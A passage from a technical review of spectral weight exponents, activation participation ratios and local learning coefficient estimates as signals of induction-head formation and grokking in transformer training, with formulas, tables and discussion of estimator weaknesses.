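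The clearest change happened between steps 512 and 1,000. In both models, the main previous-token head's attention to the preceding token rose from 0.37 to 0.95, and its phase share moved from near the bottom of the ranking to near the top. There is no checkpoint between these steps, so it is impossible to tell which change came first.

Before downloading any checkpoints, Li listed the main questions in the project plan, including whether a head's spectrum would reveal its future role. The spectrum did not reveal it. At step 512, when previous-token attention was already forming, the head that would specialise in it still ranked near the bottom.

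This is reasonable evidence that a particular head can acquire a distinctive spectrum when its function forms. However, it comes from one previous-token head in each of two closely related models, and Li identified those heads by their behavior at the end of training. The jump in rank also makes the change look larger than it was. All heads start with a phase share close to 0.50, where small differences can change the ranking a lot, and these heads had reached only 0.578 by the end of training.

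The biggest change in D affected most heads and came long after the induction circuit had formed. Anyone who watched only the median would have concluded that something important was happening then. An average α can mislead in the same way.

The signature also depends on the architecture. Li compared the five strongest previous-token heads in each of seven models. These heads had higher values of D than most heads in the three models with rotary encoding (79th to 89th percentiles), but lower values than most in the four models with other position encodings (14th to 26th percentiles). The same mechanism can therefore shift a spectral measure in opposite directions in different models. With seven models, a separation this clean would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time.

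To test whether induction needs a particular kind of spectrum, Li trained small two-layer models while penalising certain features of the QK matrix. Each training sequence had its own randomly chosen rule, which determined the next token 90 per cent of the time, so the model could succeed only by finding the rule in the context. Some models used learned absolute positions, which give every position its own vector, and others used rotary encoding.

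| Position encoding | Penalty during training | Average steps until induction formed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | None | 600 |
| Learned absolute | QK matrix must be symmetric | 1,740 |
| Rotary | None | 940 |
| Rotary | QK matrix must be symmetric | About 1,560 |
| Rotary | Directional rotary component must vanish | About 1,300 |

The penalties delayed induction, but all five models in each condition still learned the task by implementing induction another way. However, removing the directional rotary component from the main previous-token head of the trained 410-million-parameter Pythia model raised its loss on an induction task from 0.52 to 2.24. A trained circuit can therefore depend heavily on a spectral feature even if induction can form without it.

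These penalties didn't control the singular values, so the results don't show whether α has to change. A direct test would keep the singular values of every QK matrix fixed at their starting values and let training change only the singular vectors. If induction still formed at about the usual time, it wouldn't require a change in α. The transplant experiment by Borodin and colleagues gives some evidence that such a change is unnecessary, but it tested mathematical skill acquired late in training.

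### Exponents of rare-token neurons

The most direct positive claim linking tail exponents to function concerns neurons, not attention heads. In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) looked for neurons in the last MLP block that strongly affect how well a model predicts rare words. They fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured how much the loss changed. A small group of neurons affected the loss far more than the rest. Some of these made rare words more likely, and others made them less likely.

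They then fitted a tail exponent to each group's slice of the weight matrix. Their formula omits the "1 +" in the standard formula, so the values in the table are their published values plus 1.

| Model | α, neurons that boost rare words | α, neurons that suppress them | α, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 5.30 | 4.97 | 7.37 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 4.80 | 4.43 | 8.56 |
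| GPT-2 small | 3.12 | 2.57 | 7.74 |
| GPT-2 large | 4.30 | 2.84 | 9.31 |
| GPT-2 XL | 3.01 | 2.68 | 10.33 |

In all five models, the influential neurons have a lower exponent than random neurons from the same layer. After an initial period, this gap persisted through training. Both groups have had the same amount of training, so general training progress can't fully explain the gap. This makes the comparison better than one based on a single layer's exponent.

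The way the groups were chosen might explain this result, though. A neuron's effect in this test depends on how much its activation varies and on the length of its output weight vector. Selecting influential neurons therefore favours long weight vectors, and a group with a few very long vectors tends to have a more spread-out spectrum, whatever the neurons do. A fairer comparison would use random neurons whose weight vectors are similar in length to those of the influential neurons.

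Shared directions among the weight vectors probably also contribute. In the smallest Pythia model, the average cosine similarity between weight vectors is 0.141 for the boosting neurons and 0.021 for random neurons. For 50 vectors of length 1, the mean eigenvalue is 1, and these averages imply a largest eigenvalue of at least 7.9 for the boosting neurons and 2.0 for the random ones. Shared directions can't be the whole explanation, because in GPT-2 small the similarities are almost equal (0.109 and 0.089) but the exponents are far apart.

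Liu and colleagues describe the connection between specialisation and heavy tails only as potential. They also needed the ablation tests to find the neurons before they could compute the exponents. Searching for groups of neurons with a low α might find the same neurons, but it might equally find groups with some other function or none.

### Activation spectra can help to find circuits

Spectra have been more useful for locating mechanisms when researchers compute them from activations. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, feeds a set of test sequences to a model, collects each head's outputs in a matrix, and computes its participation ratio:

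PR = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), where p_i = λ_i / Σ_j λ_j.

Here the λ_i are the squared singular values of the matrix of outputs. PR is roughly the number of directions the outputs use. It is 1 if they all lie along one direction, 2 if they are spread equally over two, and 1.38 for eigenvalues of 9 and 1. A head whose output changes with the content of the text tends to have a higher PR than one whose output stays much the same.

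Xu ranks heads by how high their PR stays during training, with time measured on a logarithmic scale. The next step is to check which positions each head attends to, and the last is to switch off the selected heads and see whether the model loses the ability. Switching off the same number of other heads in the same layers serves as a control.

In a 51-million-parameter model that had to retrieve a secret code from earlier in a text, four heads in the first layer stood out at about step 800, just as the model was learning the task. Switching them off later reduced its accuracy from about 96 per cent to 20 per cent, while switching off four other heads in that layer had no visible effect. The model used different heads in each of six training runs, and the ranking identified the right ones each time without using the task's correct answers.

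The ranking still doesn't identify a mechanism on its own. Xu says it can't distinguish induction from other specialised behaviour, such as attending to the previous token. In models with around a billion parameters, most of the top-ranked heads are general-purpose heads in the first two layers. Linking a head to induction requires the check on attention.

PR was already elevated by the time three heads in a billion-parameter Pythia model formed. It may therefore give early warning, but that depends on how one defines formation. Xu counts an induction head as formed only when its attention to the right token is at least 50 times the baseline, so PR could rise while the head was already forming. PR can also be high in an untrained model. In Pythia, the PR of first-layer heads starts at about 60 and then falls sharply.

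Activation spectra have an advantage over weight spectra because the researcher chooses the inputs. Sequences that require induction make the activity of induction heads more likely to stand out. The α of a head's weights is the same whatever text the model reads, and it combines everything the head has learned, which may include several uses. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), which applies a measure of complexity to single heads, sorts the tokens that each head affects into induction patterns, nested brackets and other kinds of word sequence. If one head handles two of these, a change in its α could come from either.

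### Weibull fits to individual weights

Another proposal uses the sizes of individual weights. In a Weibull distribution, the share of weights larger than x in absolute value is

exp(−(x/scale)^shape).

A lower shape value means a more uneven distribution, and the scale sets the typical size. One might hope to use the shape to identify a component's type of function and the scale to measure training progress.

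Some measurements in *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* make it plausible that a change in an exponent could show that a particular mechanism has formed. Across 12 released models, the median Weibull shape parameter for the MLP matrices was between 1.186 and 1.204, almost the same as for untrained weights. Separately stored query and key matrices had lower medians, between 0.76 and 0.99 in two OLMo models and between 1.10 and 1.16 in five other models.

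But the study assigns matrices to classes by their place in the architecture before fitting anything. It states that the shape of the weight distribution does not measure what a component does, and that matrices with the same distribution can implement different functions. Each query or key matrix also covers all the heads in a layer, so the result can't show whether one of them performs induction. The fit leaves out the largest and smallest 10 per cent of weights, so it does not measure the tail.

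The scale is also an unreliable measure of how far training has progressed. Ding (2026), in *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics*, describes it as growing, overshooting and then relaxing. In the smallest Pythia model, the scale of the attention-output matrices fell 46 per cent from its peak, so the same value can occur early and late in training. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, it was still rising when training ended.

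The scale also depends on the data. Ding (2026), in *Data Predictability Shapes Weibull Weight-Scale Growth in Transformer Training*, continued training a small Pythia model on Wikipedia text in which some tokens had been moved. The weights grew less when the shuffling made the next token harder to predict from the previous one, and more when the learning rate was higher. The analysis leaves out the query, key and value matrices, but shuffled text would still be a useful control for α because it keeps the same tokens while removing much of the order that an induction head could use.

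### The missing measurement

No known study fits α for each head separately as induction heads form, although one may exist. *Training Dynamics of Transformer Attention Heads*, an unfinished blog post, is the closest in terms of the matrices it covers. It tracks the QK singular values of all 384 heads in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model over about 154 checkpoints.

The post reports two measures for each head. The stable rank is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one, and the other measures how evenly the eigenvalues share that sum. In the four heads the post examines most closely, one eigenvalue became dominant almost immediately, and others then partly caught up. Across the first layer, both measures dropped suddenly early in training, by amounts that differed widely between heads. In most heads, they reached their lowest point before step 20,000 and then rose slowly.

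An early collapse in so many heads looks more like a general effect of training than a sign that one mechanism has formed. The differences between heads are more promising. Their trajectories fall into two broad types, and the post doesn't establish whether these types correspond to different functions. A fairly easy first test would be to fit α to the same singular values and compare it with each head's induction score.

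A stronger test would be to train small models from scratch, save them every 100 steps or so, and fit the same number of eigenvalues in each head at every checkpoint. A modified version of Li's task would be a good control. In the original version, every sequence has its own rule for predicting the next token, so the model needs induction. If all sequences followed one rule, the model could memorise it instead, with the same architecture and length of training. Comparing heads between random seeds would also help, since a head that performs induction in one run may not do so in another.

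The main difficulty is estimating α precisely, because each head in Li's small models has at most 32 nonzero eigenvalues. If half of them lie in the tail and α is 3, the textbook standard error is 0.5. Averaging one induction head from each of 25 runs would reduce it to about 0.1, enough to detect a typical difference of 0.3 from heads in the control runs if α varied equally among those. A similar fall in α in both groups would be a sign of training in general, but a much larger fall in the induction heads as their induction scores rose would be the first good evidence that a change in α can show that this mechanism has formed.

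## How do the exponents compare with learning-coefficient estimates?

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written ℓ here, measures a trained network's complexity from the shape of the loss around its weights. Like α, ℓ can reveal stages of training without researchers knowing in advance what to look for. The evidence that ℓ changes when induction heads form is better than the evidence that α does. But α and ℓ can vary independently even in a simple linear network, and no published study appears to have correlated them.

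### What the learning coefficient measures

Take a network at a local minimum of its loss and let the loss rise by a small tolerance ε. Some of the nearby weight settings stay within the tolerance, and they fill a volume V(ε). As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ∝ ε^ℓ,

sometimes with an extra factor that is a power of ln(1/ε). Halving the tolerance divides the volume by about 2^ℓ, so it takes ℓ more bits to specify weights that are good enough. A high LLC therefore means that the weights have to be set precisely.

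Suppose a network has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The weights whose loss is within the tolerance ε form a disc of area πε, so ℓ = 1. If the loss is instead w₁²w₂⁴, the area shrinks as ε^(1/4), so ℓ = 1/4. Making the tolerance 16 times smaller divides the first area by 16 but the second only by 2.

When the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each weight, the LLC is the sum of the weights' contributions. A weight with a quadratic effect contributes 1/2, one with a quartic effect contributes 1/4, and one with no effect contributes 0. A network with d weights has an LLC of at most d/2, and the LLC behaves somewhat like half the number of weights that affect the loss. It doesn't depend on how steep the loss is, so multiplying the loss by 100 shrinks the volume but leaves the LLC the same.

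### Its place in the free energy

The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that weighs how well a solution fits against how precisely its weights have to be set. The Bayes free energy of a region of weights is minus the logarithm of the average of exp(−n · loss) over that region, where n is the number of training examples. Most of the average comes from weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. These fill a volume of roughly n^(-ℓ), so the free energy is approximately

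n · loss + ℓ · ln n.

Suppose one solution has a loss 0.001 lower than another's but an LLC 50 higher. With 10,000 examples, the better fit lowers its free energy by 10 units and the extra complexity raises it by 460, so the simpler solution has lower free energy and is favored. Beyond about 670,000 examples, the more complex one is favored. Results like this have been proved for Bayesian inference, where the weights are random draws from a probability distribution. Whether ordinary training follows the same rule is an open question.

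The score that Wilson and colleagues compute from final-layer eigenvalues is also a free energy. It requires no data but covers only that layer, whereas the formula here uses the loss to cover all the weights.

### Estimating it from a checkpoint

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate ℓ by sampling instead. Suppose that one draws weights near the checkpoint with probability proportional to exp(−nβ · loss). By the volume law, the amount of volume with excess loss close to ε is proportional to ε^(ℓ−1), and averaging ε over this distribution gives ℓ/(nβ). Rearranging gives the estimator:

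ℓ ≈ nβ · (average sampled loss − loss at the checkpoint), with β = 1/ln n.

The gap in loss is usually small. With 100,000 examples, nβ is about 8,700, so an LLC of 50 corresponds to a gap of less than 0.006.

To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise:

1. Start at the checkpoint.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a small batch and move the weights a little way downhill.
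3. Pull the weights back towards the checkpoint. A setting called the localisation strength determines how hard.
4. Add a little Gaussian noise to every weight.
5. Repeat, discard the early steps, and average the loss over the rest.

The method for estimating the local learning coefficient (LLC) was accurate in tests on linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the true value is known. Those tests used 10,000 to 50,000 steps per estimate and kept only the last tenth. Estimates for other networks often come from much shorter runs. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives 200 to 1,000 draws per chain as typical, after 100 to 500 discarded steps. The accuracy on linear networks therefore supports many published LLC curves only indirectly.

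### Weaknesses of the estimate

If the step size is too small or there are too few steps, the sampler doesn't explore enough and the estimate is too low. If the step size is too large, the estimate is too high or the sampler diverges. The estimate can even be negative, which a true LLC cannot be, if the sampler moves into a region with lower loss than the checkpoint. A stronger pull towards the checkpoint prevents this, but if it is too strong, the estimate mostly reflects the pull rather than the loss.

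The localisation strength has a large effect on the LLC estimate. When *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking* re-estimated the LLC of one trained model with different strengths, the estimate changed in proportion to the logarithm of the strength. Choosing the strength is therefore much the same problem for the LLC as choosing the tail cutoff is for α. Lau and colleagues recommend comparing values between closely related models, using the same sampler settings throughout, and not drawing strong conclusions from a single value.

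The LLC is defined only at a local minimum, which is a further problem for checkpoints from the middle of training. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) applies the estimator to them anyway and reports stable results when the localisation is strong enough. But strong localisation can also hide the shape of the loss, so stability alone doesn't show that the estimates are right.

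Three papers from 2026 try to address these problems. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* notes that SGLD is not guaranteed to converge here, and offers an algorithm that always finds the exact coefficient, but only for polynomials in two variables. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* replaces SGLD with the No-U-Turn sampler. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* keeps SGLD but adapts the step size for each weight, and measures regret (how far an agent falls short of the best possible reward) instead of the usual loss.

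### A network in which α and ℓ separate

A two-layer linear network shows how different the exponents are from learning-coefficient estimates. The network multiplies its input by a 100 × 100 matrix W₁ and then by a second 100 × 100 matrix W₂. It reproduces a target matrix B, whose singular values are all non-zero, if and only if W₂W₁ = B.

The network has 20,000 weights. Any invertible W₁ gives the same loss if W₂ = BW₁⁻¹, so 10,000 directions in weight space, one for each entry of W₁, leave the loss unchanged. The other 10,000 directions change the product W₂W₁ and raise the loss quadratically, provided that the inputs vary in every direction. Each of these contributes 1/2 to the learning coefficient, so ℓ = 5,000.

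A formula by Aoyagi, which Lau and colleagues reproduce, gives the same answer. For a target of full rank, all but its first term vanish, leaving

ℓ = (−r² + r(inputs + outputs))/2 = (−100² + 100 · 200)/2 = 5,000,

where r is the rank of the target, the number of its non-zero singular values. *From Global to Local* (2025) notes that Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among the optimal solutions and doesn't say which solutions attain it. In this network they all do. Multiplying W₁ by an invertible matrix S and W₂ by S⁻¹ turns any solution into any other, and a smooth, invertible change of variables like this leaves the LLC unchanged.

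Neither the α of a single factor nor the α of the product gives any information about ℓ here. W₁ could be the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues are all equal, or its eigenvalues could follow a power law with α = 2 or α = 4. The network computes the same function in each case because W₂ compensates. The target can also change, and ℓ is still 5,000 for any distribution of B's singular values, as long as none of them is zero.

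The LLC depends on the target's rank, and so on how many singular values are exactly zero, whereas α depends on how the largest eigenvalues are spread. The formula gives 4,687.5 for a target of rank 50 and 3,750 for a target of zero. Removing just one singular value, however, doesn't lower ℓ and only adds a logarithmic factor to the volume law.

### Why an estimate can still respond to small singular values

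The exact ℓ describes what happens as the tolerance shrinks to zero. An estimate from a finite sample uses a positive tolerance, at which a very small singular value is hard to distinguish from zero.

If the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1 and the loss is half the squared error, setting a singular value c of the product to zero raises the loss by c²/2. With 100,000 examples, the sampler readily accepts an increase of about 1/(nβ), or 0.000115, so sampling hardly distinguishes a c below about 0.015 from zero. If many of the target's singular values are that small, the estimate will be closer to the LLC of a lower-rank target.

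The pull towards the checkpoint has a similar effect. If moving a distance w in some direction raises the loss by hw²/2, where h is the curvature, that direction should add 1/2 to the LLC. With localisation strength g, it adds

½ · nβh/(nβh + g)

instead. For 100,000 examples and a curvature of 0.001, this is 0.45 at g = 1, 0.23 at g = 10 and 0.04 at g = 100. More data brings it back towards 1/2. If a network's curvatures are spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in g removes roughly the same number of directions. That would produce the logarithmic relationship in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking*, which the paper itself attributes to the volume growing exponentially as the sampler becomes less localised.

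In the two-layer linear network, there is one curvature, λ_i + μ_j, for each pair of an eigenvalue λ_i of W₁ᵀW₁ and an eigenvalue μ_j of W₂ᵀW₂. A change in the weight spectra can therefore change the LLC estimate even though the true LLC stays at 5,000. But the estimate and α need not change together, because the estimate is most sensitive to directions where both eigenvalues are small, while α is fitted to the large eigenvalues.

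### Stages in a two-layer language model

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads. They treated plateaus, where the smoothed LLC curve briefly stops rising or falling, as boundaries between stages. They looked for changes in the model's behavior only after identifying these boundaries.

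| Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changed in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | It learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens and began to use position |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Previous-token heads strengthened |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads formed |
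| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | No significant change found |

A separate test supports each description. At the end of the first stage, for example, the model's predictions were closest to those based on pairs of neighbouring tokens. Hoogland and colleagues found that setting the model's position vectors to zero began to worsen its performance during the second stage. In the fourth, two heads in the second layer began to perform induction, and in-context learning improved.

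The LLC seems to provide information here that the loss curve doesn't. The loss fell almost as much in the last stage as in the fourth, but the LLC rose only about a fifth as much, even though the last stage was nearly four times as long. Training runs with other seeds had similar stages.

The evidence that an LLC change can identify induction is weaker. About 85 per cent of the net rise came before the previous-token heads strengthened, so the largest changes correspond to much simpler skills. The LLC also fell while one half of the induction circuit was strengthening and rose while the other half formed. Hoogland and colleagues don't know why it fell. The stage boundaries also don't mark exactly when each change began. In the second stage, some first-layer heads were already attending more to the previous token, and the heads that later formed the circuit had begun to read from and write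 to shared directions before their attention patterns changed.

The changes add up to only about 58, which is also puzzling because the maximum for 3 million parameters is 1.5 million. Much of this gap may be real, because networks have many directions that barely affect the loss. But strong localisation and short sampling runs would also make the estimates too low.

A second model, with about 50,000 parameters, learned linear regression from examples in its input. Its LLC rose by 170 in the first two stages and then fell by 56 in the next two, although its loss kept improving. During the fall, many of the weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero, and the weights that read out its answer collapsed similarly. Hoogland and colleagues suspect this explains part of the fall, because it leaves many other weights with no effect on the output.

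Here, changes in the LLC and the weight spectra may have a common cause. The model's embedding matrices also lost singular values near the end of the second stage, and in the linear example, losing enough singular values lowers the LLC. But Hoogland and colleagues don't report α for these matrices, and losing small singular values can leave a fitted tail unchanged. In the regression model, they compared the LLC with simpler measures, using summary statistics of the Hessian (the curvature of the loss). These statistics did not show the clear stage boundaries that the LLC did.

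### The refined LLC of single heads

A whole-model LLC can't show which attention head has changed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, by Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, therefore samples only one head's weights and holds the rest of the model fixed. One can also refine the LLC by data, for instance by computing the loss on source code instead of general text.

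Wang and colleagues applied this to a two-layer attention-only language model and followed each head's refined LLC through training. The curves separated as heads took on different roles, and heads with similar roles had similar curves. The groups included previous-token heads, induction heads and heads that had memorised common token sequences. They checked the groups by switching heads off and seeing which tokens the model then predicted worse. This work also led them to a previously undescribed circuit for token sequences.

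This is closer to evidence for a specific mechanism than anything available for α, because it compares heads within the same training run. But the model is small, and determining what a head does required the separate tests because the curve alone doesn't show it.

The refined LLC can also change when heads in different layers align, which α can miss. Until an earlier head writes along the direction that an induction head reads, small changes in how strongly the induction head reads that direction barely affect the loss, so they contribute little to its refined LLC. Once the two heads align, the same changes affect the loss more, and the induction head's refined LLC should rise even if its α stays the same.

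Because of this sensitivity, a rise in one head's refined LLC may come from a change in another layer, even if the head itself hasn't changed. A change in the α of a head's QK matrix, however, must come from that head's weights.

### Learning coefficients and grokking

Singular learning theory offers an explanation of grokking. Once a network fits its training data perfectly, the memorised solution and the general one have almost the same training loss, so which one is favoured depends on the term ℓ · ln n. Verma's modular-addition network had about 4,700 training examples. If the general solution's LLC were lower by 100, its free energy would be lower by about 846, equivalent to reducing the average training loss by 0.18. The theory therefore predicts that the LLC falls when a network groks, if the general solution is the simpler one.

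That proviso needs checking in each case because a low LLC doesn't always mean a simple rule. Lau and colleagues construct a model with a single weight that can represent either the identity function or a random lookup table. The lookup table has the lower LLC, 1/16 compared with 1/2 for the identity function, because the model's formula makes the lookup table easier to reach. They consider the example contrived but use it to stress that the LLC measures complexity for a particular model, not the complexity of the task.

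The free energy also compares solutions at a given number of examples, so it doesn't predict how many training steps the change should take. Its two main terms don't include weight decay either, which largely determined whether and when Verma's networks grokked. Across 210 runs, almost none grokked with a weight decay below about 0.016, and raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 shortened the delay from 1,090 epochs to 83. A difference in LLC could explain why the general solution is preferable in the end, but not this timing.

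Testing the account is difficult because the estimator is least reliable during grokking. The true LLC is defined using the loss on the whole data distribution, but the estimator uses the training loss, and the two losses differ when a network overfits. A memorised solution can be a minimum of the training loss without being close to a minimum of the loss on the whole distribution.

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) tests the theory on grokking and other abrupt changes in small models. To keep its LLC estimates stable, it had to tune the sampler for different experiments, with step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003 and between 400 and 2,000 steps. A free-energy prediction requires the size of the difference between two LLCs, not just which is larger, so its success depends heavily on these settings. In grokking networks, α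 similarly depends on the cutoff used in the fit, but repeating the fit with other cutoffs takes only seconds.

### α and the LLC side by side

| | α | LLC of the whole model | Refined LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data required | None | Examples and a loss function | Examples, possibly of one chosen kind |
| Cost per checkpoint | One matrix decomposition per matrix | Hundreds to tens of thousands of sampling steps | A separate sampling run for each component |
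| Most troublesome setting | Tail cutoff | Step size, localisation strength | Step size, localisation strength |
| Unaffected by | Rotating the matrix or rescaling all of it | Any smooth, invertible change of variables (true only of the exact value) | The same, within the component |
| Resolution | Any matrix, but imprecise for single heads | None | Single heads and types of data |
| Usual direction during training | Falls early, then levels off or reverses | Rises early, sometimes falls later | Varies between heads |
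| Evidence of a link to induction heads | None | Changes at about the same time in a small model | Induction heads have their own characteristic curves in a small model |

Estimating the LLC takes much more computation than computing α. In one image-network experiment, Lau and colleagues trained for 30,000 steps with 512 images per batch and estimated the LLC every 1,000 steps. Each estimate used 3,000 sampling steps with 2,048 images per step. In total, the estimates processed about twelve times as many images as the training did. Computing α at the same checkpoints would take a tiny fraction of that computation.

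Unevenly rescaling one layer can change its α even when the next layer compensates, but the exact LLC stays the same. The LLC estimate is only partly invariant, because such a rescaling can change both the volume at any non-zero tolerance and the distances that determine how strongly the sampler is pulled towards the checkpoint.

The sign of the correlation between α and the LLC depends on what one compares. During training, α usually falls while the LLC rises, but both seem to be lower in networks trained with smaller batches. Lau and colleagues found that smaller batches gave ResNet18 a lower LLC and higher test accuracy. In Martin and Mahoney's MiniAlexNet, smaller batches gave heavier tails, and so a lower α, again with higher accuracy. However, nobody has measured both α and the LLC in the same network.

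A heavier tail can therefore accompany either a higher or a lower LLC. This is a reason not to use α as an easily computed substitute for the LLC, even if the two prove strongly correlated within some training runs.

### The two measures on the same run

Verma's long grokking run comes closest to a direct comparison. He fitted α and estimated the LLC at the same 11 checkpoints between epochs 100 and 20,000, using three chains of 200 draws for each LLC estimate. But he compared the LLC with the spread of attention entropy across heads instead of with α. A head's attention entropy is high when it attends to many tokens about equally and low when it concentrates on one.

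The correlation between the LLC and this spread was 0.46, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.82. With 11 checkpoints, a correlation has to reach about 0.60 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Verma says the result is compatible with anything from no relationship to a strong one, but he still concludes that the two measures are complementary. The interval is too wide to support that conclusion. He describes the test as a benchmark against the refined LLC, but it pairs one LLC value with one spread value at each checkpoint, so it doesn't test whether either measure can pick out a particular head.

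Verma doesn't give the LLC at each checkpoint, so readers can't calculate its correlation with α from the paper. The correlation would be weak evidence of a relationship anyway, because α fell steeply between the first two checkpoints in this run and then stayed low. If α had been exactly constant from the second checkpoint on, any quantity that rose by the same amount at every checkpoint would have a correlation of −0.5 with it, even if the two were unrelated. Nearly all the information about α comes from one interval of 400 epochs, so a useful comparison would need many more checkpoints within that interval and more than one seed.

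Interventions could be more informative than further correlations between curves. In another experiment, Verma reset two of a model's eight heads to random weights partway through training. At a weight decay of 0.05, this lowered the peak spread of attention entropy by 0.055 on average over ten pairs of runs (p = 0.0045). Shrinking the weights without resetting any heads made no significant difference. The entropy measure therefore responds to how the heads are organised and not just to the size of the weights. Nobody seems to have tested α or the LLC in a comparable way.
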